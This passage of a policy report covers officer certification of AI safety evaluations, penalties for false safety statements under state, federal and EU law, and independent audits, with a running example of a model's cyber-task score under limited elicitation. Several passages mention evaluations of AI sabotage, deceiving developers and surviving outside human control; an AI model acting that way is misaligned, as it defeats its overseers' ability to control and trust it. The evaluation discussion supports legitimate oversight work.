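> 3. We allowed 10 million tokens per attempt. The score was still rising at that limit, and we did not test a higher one. The annex lists every method we tried and how much each one helped.
> 4. If the 150 tasks are a sample of such attacks, our results are compatible with a success rate of 34 to 50 per cent. The range widens to 30 to 54 per cent once we allow for groups of related tasks that the model tends to pass or fail together. A skilled user might do better than we did.
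> 5. To my knowledge, the report omits no run, excluded task or staff objection that could change its conclusion.
> 6. I am responsible for the procedures that bring such information to me. I checked them within the past 90 days and told the board and our outside assessor about the weaknesses I found.
> 7. If I learn that any of this was wrong or is no longer true, I will publish a correction within seven days.

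The official can add "the model has not crossed the threshold" only if the framework defines the threshold as a score on these tasks under this set-up. Otherwise she doesn't know whether the statement is true and shouldn't sign it.

The third item is the one most likely to change what the company does. Few executives would want to publish that the score was still rising when their team stopped testing. Some would order the larger test instead, which is a better result than any signature. This will work only if the form requires officers to disclose unfavorable facts. The SEC prescribes the wording of Sarbanes-Oxley certificates, so nearly all of them are the same and a reader learns little from any one. An AI certificate would need blanks for the budget, the methods and the score at the limit. It should also let an officer explain why she cannot sign, as the 2002 order did, because officers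 who can only answer "yes" are more likely to certify something false.

Sarbanes-Oxley requires both the chief executive and the chief financial officer, who knows the figures, to certify a company's financial reports. An AI developer could similarly have both its chief executive and its head of evaluations certify its safety evaluations. If only the head of evaluations signed, the company could overrule her on the release date and still blame her if something went wrong.

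### When better elicitation finds 60 per cent

Suppose the officer signs in good faith. Six months later, another team gives the model a better scaffold and 100 million tokens per attempt, and it solves 90 of the same 150 tasks (60 per cent).

If she had signed only that the model could not solve half the tasks, her statement would have been false when she made it, because the model already had the ability. She didn't know this, so she would have committed no offence under a rule like section 906. Every line of the longer statement may still be true. Whether she deserves blame depends on what the company knew when she signed. The longer statement gives an investigator specific claims to check, which helps answer the fair objection that careful drafting has made her impossible to blame.

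If nobody had built the better scaffold when the officer certified the score, and she disclosed that the score was still rising, she did what an honest officer can do. Punishing her for the later result would also give developers a reason to stop testing models after release.

If an engineer asked for the larger budget and a manager refused because it would delay the release, the report omitted an important staff objection. The officer's fifth item is then false if she knew about the objection. If she didn't, the sixth item is in question, because the procedures she vouched for let a manager suppress it. If she had told her staff not to put such objections in writing, she knew the sixth item was misleading when she signed it. The duty to maintain internal controls therefore applies even to an officer who can truthfully say that nobody told her about the engineer.

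One consequence under Sarbanes-Oxley may not depend on what the executive knew. If misconduct forces a company to restate its accounts, section 304 makes the chief executive and chief financial officer repay any bonuses from the 12 months after the faulty accounts first came out, along with any profits from selling the company's shares in that period. The U.S. Code doesn't explicitly require the misconduct to be their own. A similar rule for AI could make an executive repay her bonus from the release if someone had buried the engineer's request, but not if the better scaffold was simply new.

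Whoever was at fault, the framework's extra safeguards are due as soon as the developer learns of the 90 successes. With only an annual affirmation like the Pentagon's, the old statement could stand for months. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would give an IVO seven days to report that an earlier finding no longer holds. The seventh item of the model statement gives the executive the same deadline, and she can't claim ignorance once she has seen the new score.

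## Penalties for false statements

An officer who signs a false safety statement has little to fear if no law punishes it. California's attorney general can already seek a fine from a developer that makes false claims about catastrophic risk, and the attorneys general of New York and Illinois will be able to do so from 1 January 2027. How much these laws deter depends on what the attorney general has to prove, how likely anyone is to find the falsehood, and how large the fine is.

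### What makes a statement punishable

A statement has to be false or misleading. "The model solved 63 of 150 tasks" is easy to check against the logs. But a statement can mislead even if every word is true. If the invented developer ran the test twice, scored 42 and 51 per cent, and published only the 42, readers would wrongly conclude that no run had crossed the threshold. Opinions such as "we judge the risk to be low" are harder to judge. In *Omnicare* (2015), a securities case, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. Such an opinion can still mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis.

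Most of these laws also require the falsehood to be material, meaning it could affect a decision. Hiding 12 successes would be material, but reporting 63 successes when there were 64 probably would not, because both numbers are well below the 75 that trigger extra safeguards.

Liability also depends on the speaker's state of mind. The hardest standard for a prosecutor to meet is knowledge, which means the speaker knew the statement was false. Recklessness means the speaker ignored an obvious risk that it was false, and negligence means a reasonable person would have taken more care. The law may excuse an honest mistake.

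The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids developers of frontier models to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such a statement about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, and it does not mention whether the developer knew a statement was false. A company could therefore breach the act if an executive made a claim she sincerely believed but had no reasonable basis for, which is close to a negligence test. The act does not specify who has to prove good faith.

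The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, has almost the same wording. The earlier version banned only "knowingly" false or misleading statements and omissions, and only in documents produced under the act, according to the National Law Review. The amended ban also covers interviews and sales pitches. In both states, the fines apply only to large developers, so a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue is barred from lying about catastrophic risk but cannot be fined under these acts for doing so.

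Illinois modelled much of its act on these two laws. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), false statements can lead to a fine, and false information in a developer's registration carries a separate penalty of $1,000 a day. Only the attorney general can enforce the act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Section 4(e) of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, is narrower in that it covers only the transparency report, and only statements that the developer knows to be inaccurate or to convey a false impression. But it is also broader, because it doesn't require the inaccuracy to be material. It would therefore cover a knowingly false list of the languages a model supports as well as a knowingly false test result. The bill also exempts good-faith statements, although few statements that a developer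 knows to be inaccurate could qualify.

| Law | Statements covered | State of mind | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Any about catastrophic risk, its management or compliance with the framework | None stated, but honest and reasonable statements are exempt | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
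| FRONTIER Act as introduced, section 4(e) | Those in transparency reports | Knowledge | $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced, section 5(p) | Those in the largest developers' responses to outside assessments | None stated, but the falsehood or omission must be material | The same |
| EU AI Act, article 101 | General-purpose model developers' answers to the European Commission's requests for information | Intent or negligence | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

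The Illinois fines are the same as New York's. The European Commission has been able to impose the fines in article 101 since 2 August 2026. Article 99 of the same act sets a lower maximum, €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover, for companies that give misleading information to national authorities or notified bodies. Both articles cover incomplete as well as incorrect answers, but only answers that officials have requested, so a false sentence in a public system card isn't enough for a fine under either article.

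### General laws against deception

Older laws also apply to AI developers, and some carry much heavier penalties. The False Claims Act covers anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money, or a false statement material to such a claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so an executive can't avoid liability by refusing to check. Violators owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of $14,308 to $28,619 per claim at 2025 rates. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds.

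The False Claims Act would not apply to the hypothetical developer's system card alone, because nobody paid the company federal money because of it. If the developer sold the model to a federal agency under a contract that required the developer to follow its own safety framework, every invoice it sent while knowingly violating the framework could be a false claim.

Under section 1001 of the federal criminal code, anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction faces up to five years in prison. The speaker doesn't have to be under oath or gain money. A lie to a federal institute testing a model could violate the section. A lie on a company's own website is less clearly covered, because it may not concern a federal matter.

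Securities law forbids materially misleading statements in connection with the sale of shares, including shares in private companies. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes a suit that investors brought against General Motors and its driverless-car company, Cruise. In October 2023 a Cruise car struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. In March 2025 a federal judge let parts of the suit proceed, after comparing what Cruise told the public with the fuller account in its regulatory record. The confidential risk summaries that large AI developers must now send to state agencies could allow a similar comparison.

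Cruise had also left the dragging out of a report to federal safety regulators. In November 2024 it admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, the US Attorney's office in San Francisco announced.

Consumer law covers what companies tell their customers. New York General Business Law's *Unfair, deceptive, or abusive acts and practices unlawful* (2026) applies to any business in the state, and the attorney general can now act on a single instance, according to the National Law Review. The Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv Technologies in November 2024 of exaggerating how well its AI-based scanners detected weapons. The settlement barred the company from making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts, but it didn't include a fine.

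These general laws would matter more if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act. As introduced in the U.S. House, the bill would stop states from enforcing new obligations on AI developers about risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. It would probably displace the false-statement clauses in the three state acts, but it would leave general consumer-protection laws in place.

### MORSECORP's score

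The closest precedent for punishing a false self-assessment comes from the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules. Before the Pentagon introduced the certification scheme described in the previous section, it already required contractors to score themselves against the same 110 security requirements. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for most requirements it hasn't met, so scores range from 110 to −203.

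In January 2021 MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure in the department's system until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed the company. In March 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that MORSECORP would pay $4.6 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act. The whistleblower who brought the original suit received $851,000, or 18.5 per cent of the settlement.

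MORSECORP admitted these facts, but because it settled, no court decided whether it knew in 2021 that 104 was wrong. Its position was much weaker after July 2022, because by then it had the consultant's figure and it left the old one in place for about 11 months. An AI developer would be in a similar position if an outside team found that its model solved 60 per cent of the tasks and the developer kept publishing 42 per cent.

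A self-assessment can also be false because it describes the wrong system. In September 2025 the research corporation of the Georgia Institute of Technology agreed to pay $875,000, without admitting liability, to settle a suit under the same act. Two former members of Georgia Tech's cybersecurity team had started the case. The government alleged that Georgia Tech had reported a score of 98 for a "fictitious" computing environment that did not correspond to any system it would use for the contracts. The AI equivalent would be to certify a test of one version of a model and release another.

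Both cases were simpler than most disputes over AI safety claims would be, because the government had written the requirements and the scoring rules.

### How large a fine would have to be

Gary Becker set out the basic economics of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Let *G* be what a company gains from a false statement, *p* the probability that the authorities detect and prove it, and *F* the fine. A company that cares only about its average profit will tell the truth if

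*p* × *F* > *G*.

Suppose the invented developer can release its model two weeks earlier and earn an extra $50 million by falsely reporting that the model is below the threshold. If the chance of detection is 10 per cent, the fine has to exceed $50 million ÷ 0.1 = $500 million.

California's maximum fine is $1 million. At a 10 per cent chance of detection, the expected fine is $100,000, a five-hundredth of the developer's $50 million gain. Even if the state caught every false statement, the developer would still be $49 million ahead. New York's higher fine for repeat violations helps only if a court counts a great many of them. At the maximum rates, it would take 168 violations to exceed $500 million, the fine needed to offset the gain at a 10 per cent chance of detection.

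Both states originally proposed larger penalties, though these would also have been far too small in this example. A California Assembly committee analysis records that amendments reduced SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million and added the exception for good faith. New York cut its fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

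The FRONTIER Act's daily count could produce a much larger total. If a false report stayed online for 180 days and a court counted each day, the maximum would be $180 million. The total would reach the necessary fine only after more than 500 days. But a developer could argue that it made the statement only once, when it published the report, so the violation didn't continue. Congress could settle this by defining each day without a correction as a new violation.

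Of the fines in the table, only the European one rises with the company's turnover. Three per cent of turnover exceeds $500 million once turnover passes about $16.7 billion. A legislature could instead tie the fine to the company's gain. To deter false statements, the fine would have to be more than 1/*p* times the gain, where *p* is the chance of detection. If that chance is 10 per cent, the fine would have to be more than ten times the gain. If the government's loss equals the company's gain, the triple damages in the False Claims Act deter only when the chance of detection is above one in three, leaving aside the penalties for each claim.

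The calculation leaves out other consequences of being caught, such as lawsuits, lost customers or a court order to change the company's practices. If exposure would cost the developer $499 million in lost business, California's $1 million penalty would bring the total to the necessary $500 million, but nearly all the deterrence would come from the lost business. The calculation also treats the company as one person, although a manager whose bonus depends on the release date gains from an early release while the shareholders pay the fine. An executive may also fear prison or disgrace much more than a fine on her employer, which is one reason to combine company fines with the personal certification described earlier.

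### Raising the chance of detection

The necessary fine falls as detection improves. Detection requires someone to suspect the false statement and the authorities to prove it. Suppose ten employees know that the developer hid a higher score, and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one will report it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. If the authorities can use the records to prove one in four reported cases, the overall chance of detection is 10 per cent, as in the example.

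If protection from retaliation doubled each employee's chance of reporting to 10 per cent, and complete logs let the state prove four cases in five, the chance of a report would rise to 65 per cent and the chance of both a report and proof to 52 per cent. The fine would then have to exceed only about $96 million. The probabilities are invented, and the calculation ignores employees' influence on each other, but it shows how much a legislature could gain from measures other than a larger fine.

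SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include a catastrophe, a loss of control that injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their superiors or a colleague with power to investigate. The act doesn't protect them if they tell a journalist.

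If the employee sues for retaliation and shows that her report contributed to the company's action against her, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director accused in a report doesn't receive it. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

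Illinois has similar protections, including the anonymous channel, according to Morrison Foerster. The National Law Review reported that the earlier version of New York's act also protected employees, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) has no whistleblower section. New York employees can still use the state's general labour law, which protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal or a substantial public danger. The FRONTIER Act as introduced also has no whistleblower section.

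None of the AI laws rewards whistleblowers. Under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower usually receives between 15 and 30 per cent of what the government recovers. If a whistleblower received the same percentage of California's maximum fine as the MORSECORP whistleblower received in that case, the reward would be $185,000, which is little compensation for someone who may never work at a leading AI company again. A reward scheme would therefore need larger fines to be much of an incentive.

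The rules on records are also limited. SB 53 requires a developer to keep for five years any information it removed from a published document. It has no general requirement to keep test logs, and without them an investigator may be unable to show that a second run took place. A law could require developers to keep complete logs for the same five years and to file hashes of the logs with the state before publishing a result.

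### The first allegation under SB 53

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as having "High" ability in cybersecurity under its safety framework. It was the company's first release at that level. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. As Fortune reported that month, the group argued that the framework required any model with this rating to have safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception or sabotage, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

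OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said indirect tests and its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had not found such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it would clarify it. It also told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law. The Midas Project countered that OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and so couldn't rule it out.

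If OpenAI wrongly claimed to have followed its framework, SB 53's exception for honest and reasonable statements might protect it, since an ambiguous rule can support more than one reasonable reading. But SB 53 also makes it a violation for a large developer to fail to comply with its own framework, and that clause has no exception for good faith. An attorney general could therefore concede that OpenAI was sincere and still seek a fine if the framework did require the safeguards.

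OpenAI wrote the framework, and its unclear wording makes a violation harder to prove. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the side that wrote it. SB 53 has no such rule for safety frameworks, and adding one would give developers a reason to write clearly.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and no public lawsuit or fine over the release appears to have followed. No developer appears to have paid a penalty for a false statement under SB 53 either. The law has been in force for less than a year, and such investigations are slow, so the lack of cases is not evidence that developers have been truthful.

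### Vaguer statements and less testing

The Midas Project could make its accusation because OpenAI had published the model's rating and its own interpretation of the rule. A company that had published less would have been harder to accuse. Critics therefore fear that penalties will lead developers to write vague statements or avoid tests whose results might contradict their claims.

The Cruise case supports the first concern. Executives had called the cars "fully driverless" and said they had "Level 4" autonomy. The judge let investors sue over "Level 4", because an engineering standard defines it, but not over "fully driverless", which investors would have taken to mean only that no safety driver was on board. Pao and colleagues, who are partners at a law firm that advises companies, conclude that companies are safer using "plain, nontechnical language" in public. They add that courts often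 treat general statements about safety as puffery, too vague for anyone to rely on. Under that advice, "we test our models rigorously" is safer for a company than "the model solved 63 of 150 tasks", although it is much less useful to the reader.

A legislature can discourage vague reports by prescribing what developers must state. SB 53 already requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments and the results, and a missing summary carries the same maximum fine as a false one. But a summary can leave out a lot of detail. If the law required the details in the officer's model statement, a vague report would itself be a violation.

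It is harder to stop developers from testing less. A rule that punishes only known falsehoods, like section 4(e) of the federal bill, gives developers a reason not to find out whether their claims are true. California's exception is better here because a claim that a model is safe is hardly reasonable if nobody has tested the model. Requiring a minimum amount of testing, such as the 20 business days in the EU Code of Practice, would also help.

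Developers also need to know that an honest error won't ruin them, especially if fines rise to hundreds of millions of dollars. Legislators could keep the exception for good faith and reduce the fine for a company that promptly corrects its own mistake. Such a rule would have given MORSECORP a reason to report its score of −142 in July 2022. Pao and colleagues also advise companies to document the factual basis of each claim before they make it, and an investigator would want that record.

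### The officer's hard case

These rules lead to different results for the officer whose model later solved 60 per cent of the tasks. Suppose first that the better scaffold did not exist when she signed. If her company had claimed that the model could not solve half the tasks, the claim was false and material. The FRONTIER Act's clause would not apply, because nobody at the company knew. To be excused in California, the company would also need to have been reasonable, which is doubtful if its own test showed the score still rising when the tokens ran out. The longer statement, which disclosed the rising score, would be true, so the company would need no excuse.

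Suppose instead that a manager had refused the engineer's request for a larger token budget, and the report left this out. The omission could make the report misleading, and it is probably material, since the extra tokens might have let the model exceed 75 successes. The officer may not have known about the refusal. But the AI laws fine the company, and courts commonly treat what an employee learns on the job as known to the employer, so the company could be liable because of what the manager knew. A criminal charge against the officer would still require proof of her own knowledge.

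The engineer's job is to assess the model's dangers, so SB 53 probably protects her if she reports the matter to the attorney general. Her dated email asking for more tokens, together with the manager's answer, could be the best evidence in the case.

Good faith no longer protects the company if it repeats the old claim after learning of the 90 successes. It is less clear whether leaving the old report online also breaks the law, because the state laws and the federal bill forbid making a false statement but don't explicitly require a correction. If a court counted each day separately under the FRONTIER Act, a correction after seven days would limit the fine to $7 million, while a delay as long as MORSECORP's could bring a fine of more than $300 million. In California, the maximum for that one statement would be $1 million in either case.

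## What an independent audit examines and how much assurance it gives

A state can fine a developer for a false safety statement only if somebody finds out that it is false. An outsider with access to the company's records is well placed to find this out, which is one reason legislators want independent audits. But people use the word "audit" for three different jobs that outsiders can do at an AI company.

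| Job | Question | What the outsider needs | Possible finding in the running case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | What can the model do? | The model itself, and time to push it | With a better scaffold, it solves 90 of the 150 tasks |
| Compliance audit | Did the developer follow its own safety framework? | Logs, dated records, minutes and interviews | Yes |
| Adequacy assessment | Are the framework and the safeguards good enough? | All of the above, plus knowledge of real attacks | No, because the threshold is too high |

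### Complying with a bad framework

Suppose the invented developer's framework requires its team to run the 150 tasks on the release version within 30 days of launch, with 10 million tokens per attempt, and to send the result to a safety committee. The company must add safeguards if the model solves at least 75 tasks. The team runs the tests as required and sends the committee the result, which is 63 tasks solved. A compliance auditor confirms that the tested model is the released one, counts the successes in the logs, reads the committee's minutes and reports that the company followed its framework.

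An adequacy assessor reads the same logs and sees that the score was still rising at 10 million tokens. She gets the model to solve 90 tasks by using a better scaffold and more tokens. The specialists she consults think a model that solves 45 would already seriously help criminals. She reports that the framework lets dangerous models through without extra safeguards. The auditor's report is also correct, and a newspaper could truthfully summarise it as "AI company passes independent safety audit".

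A developer can also fail a compliance audit without putting anyone in danger, for example by testing a weak model 35 days before launch instead of the promised 30. Compliance audits are therefore hardest to pass for developers that promise a lot. The invented company could make next year's audit easier to pass by raising its threshold to 90 per cent.

Legislators still tend to start with compliance, because the developer has already written the standard. Assessing adequacy requires first deciding how much risk is acceptable, which is a political question as well as a technical one.

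### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first American state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm Cooley. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had pushed for the same requirement in California and New York, but neither state's final law included it.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires independent audits of frontier developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first reaches that size, whichever is later. The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the act, which requires a developer to publish a framework and follow it, publish transparency reports, and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. Section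 10 also bans materially false statements, so the auditor has to consider whether the company's public claims were misleading. The audit does not cover the duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours, which is in section 15.

The act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is good. A framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including thresholds, but the act doesn't specify where to set them. Even the recommendations the act calls for are about how to comply better.

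The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The act mentions neither interviews nor access to the model. An auditor could argue that the job requires both, or refuse to give an opinion without them, but the company could reply that "materials" means documents. The auditor might then never learn, for example, that a manager had refused an engineer's request for a larger token budget.

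The auditor's report has to include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with section 10;
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls;
- the methods used and the kind of information reviewed;
- the people involved, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them;
- the lead auditor's signature certifying the results.

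Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The act lets the developer redact the report even when these officials ask for access to it. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, but the act doesn't explicitly give the state the right to read that copy.

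MultiState points out that the late start gives people about a year and a half to build the expertise the audits will need. But the framework duty starts on the same day as the audit duty, so the first auditors may have only a short record to examine. They will also have to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", although Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for this kind of work as nascent.

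A company that skips the audit risks the same fines as one that makes a false statement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A thorough audit of a large AI company could well cost more than the $1 million maximum fine for a first violation, so compliance depends partly on companies not wanting to be seen breaking the law.

### Two tiers in the FRONTIER Act

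The U.S. House of Representatives bill, as introduced in July 2026, would require some developers to have a compliance audit and the biggest to have an adequacy assessment as well. The lower tier covers developers that, over the previous three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would therefore include companies that spend heavily before they have much to sell. The Illinois act leaves such companies out.

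Much of the bill's audit clause matches the Illinois act almost word for word. But the bill explicitly gives the auditor timely access to staff and systems as well as records, so this auditor could interview the engineer. The audit is narrower in one respect. The auditor checks only whether the developer complied with its framework, so a misleading transparency report would matter to the audit only if it also broke the framework.

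The upper tier, for the largest developers, adds continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). The IVO judges whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The assessment covers models the company uses only internally as well as those it sells.

The bill defines risk mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. One way to apply this is to compare expected values. Let *B* be the expected benefit, *q* the probability of a catastrophe once the safeguards are in place, and *D* the damage it would do. The safeguards are then acceptable if

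*B* > *q* × *D*.

Suppose a model has an expected benefit of $20 billion and could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. If the probability of that catastrophe, *q*, is 1 per cent, the expected damage is $10 billion and the company passes, but at 3 per cent the expected damage is $30 billion and it fails. Nobody can currently estimate such a probability to within a factor of three, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence. The test also lets a large enough benefit to customers justify a risk to people who never use the model. A legislature could instead set a maximum probability, as in aviation, but an IVO would still have to estimate the model's probability of catastrophe, which would be just as hard.

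The IVO sends its reports to the developer and a new Under Secretary for AI Security at the same time. It must describe in them any material limit on its access, so a reader could see, for example, that the company had refused to let the IVO test the model without safeguards. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, to reproduce a finding or to check what has changed after an incident.

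Under the bill, an IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend development or use of the model by emergency order. For less urgent failings, the bill's section on IVOs requires the developer to respond to each recommendation but not to carry it out. The Commerce Department could add that duty through regulations.

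The upper tier has no fixed start date. The duty would begin a year after the department licensed the first IVO able to take on a client, so it would never begin if no IVO qualified. The revised bill may change some of these details.

### Outside testers in Europe and the White House Accord

A company that signs the EU Code of Practice must generally have qualified independent evaluators, as well as its own staff, test its model for each systemic risk. It doesn't need the independent evaluators if its model qualifies under the reference-model rule described earlier, or if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The Code suggests a public call open for 20 business days as one way to search. A company that finds nobody has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

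The exemption for a failed search is reasonable while there are few qualified evaluators, but the riskiest specialities, where experts are scarcest, may get the least outside testing as a result. The Code distinguishes between whether a framework is adequate and whether the signatory follows it, and requires a review of both at least once a year. The signatory conducts that review itself and reports to the EU's AI Office.

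The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is shorter and weaker. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. The National Law Review describes its four layers:

1. controls inside the company that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal;
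3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the reports of both.

This is the system of internal checks that banks use, with an outside auditor added. It would be a real improvement for the companies that had little or no internal audit when researchers scored their frameworks. But the Accord is voluntary, carries no penalty and names no agency to supervise it. According to the National Law Review, it also doesn't specify who counts as independent, what methods the auditor should use or whether the results should be published. The external auditor checks whether the company's controls work as the company intended, so a company that set itself low standards could still get a good report.

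On 3 December the companies agreed with the administration on deadlines of 31 December 2026 for hiring an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for having minimum internal standards in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the January deadline. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are any minimum standards to check against.

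Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the president called the approach "self-policing". But the Accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time, and a federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February.

| Scheme | Outsider's job | How often | What the public must see | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
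| Illinois act | Compliance audit | Yearly from 2028 | Summary and redacted report | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Compliance audit | Yearly | Summary and redacted report | If it passes |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Adequacy assessment as well | At least every six months | Summary and redacted report | If it passes |
| EU Code of Practice | Testing | For each model, unless exempt | A summary, where necessary | On companies that sign |
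| White House Accord | Checking the company's own controls | Not specified | Nothing | No |

### How much confidence an audit deserves

Two auditors can answer the same question based on very different evidence. Accountants distinguish between limited assurance, where the auditor reports finding nothing to suggest the accounts are wrong, and reasonable assurance, where the auditor has done enough work to state that they are right. Neither the Illinois act nor the Accord specifies which kind an AI auditor should provide.

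Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of one system. At the higher levels, the auditor assumes less and examines the whole company. The examples in the table below apply the scale to the invented developer.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What she might catch | Feasible now |
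|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Access to one system, and largely the company's own account of it | Marking errors and weak elicitation | Yes, the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, fewer of the company's statements, and a look at risks across the company | A manager's refusal to pay for a larger test, or a riskier model in internal use | Yes, as a near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, across all relevant systems and processes | An unreported second run that staff had agreed not to mention | No |
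| AAL-4 | Enough independent evidence to rule out material deception | Forged logs, or a weaker model substituted for the test | No |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. Fortune reported in January 2026 that AAL-4 is meant to be "treaty grade", strong enough for governments to rely on in an international agreement. The hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs described earlier may help with the upper levels once they are practical for the largest models.

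Higher levels also need more time. A tester can do AAL-1 work in the few weeks before a release. Interviews and reviews of governance records take longer, and an auditor who wanted to rule out deception would presumably have to watch training as it happened. Brundage and colleagues suggest timing each part of an audit according to how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture in depth at intervals, review the company again after a release or a serious incident, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically. Each finding would list the assumptions it depends on and would lapse when one of them stopped being true.

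A simple calculation shows why the level matters. Say a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the developer's claim is false. A weak audit would catch a false claim 30 per cent of the time, a strong one would catch it 90 per cent of the time, and neither ever raises a false alarm. After a clean report from the weak audit, the chance that the claim is false is

(0.2 × 0.7)/(0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15 per cent.

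After a clean report from the strong audit, the probability is (0.2 × 0.1)/(0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8), or about 2 per cent. The weak audit barely reduces the reader's doubt, but both companies can say they passed an independent audit.

Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which do or could sell this kind of work, so they have some interest in a growing market for audits. That is a reason to be cautious about how much auditing they recommend, but it doesn't count against the distinction between the levels.

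### What outside reviews have found

Most outside assessments of AI still use publicly available information and products, according to Brundage and colleagues. The better-documented exceptions suggest what auditors can find with more access.

In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, described earlier, METR rejected some of the evidence but accepted the conclusion. In its review of the pilot report on Claude Opus 4, METR also agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low but disputed some of the arguments. These reviews are closer to adequacy assessments than to compliance audits, because METR examined whether Anthropic's reasoning supported its conclusion. However, they covered only the risks Anthropic chose to write about, and a reviewer's agreement is weaker evidence when the company invited the review than when it couldn't have refused it.

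When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it did much of the measuring itself. It estimated that the model had a 50 per cent chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about two hours and 17 minutes. It judged GPT-5 unlikely to cause a catastrophe by speeding up AI research, sabotaging AI developers or surviving outside human control. METR did not assess whether the model could help with biological weapons. OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered a checklist of questions about how it had trained the model. METR could not check most of those answers, so its conclusion depended partly on trusting OpenAI, as one would expect at AAL-1.

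Government institutes have mostly worked as testers. Before OpenAI released o1, the American institute tested it on 40 public cybersecurity challenges. o1 solved 45 per cent, and the best of the earlier models tested for comparison solved 35 per cent. The American and British institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. They did not declare the model safe to release.

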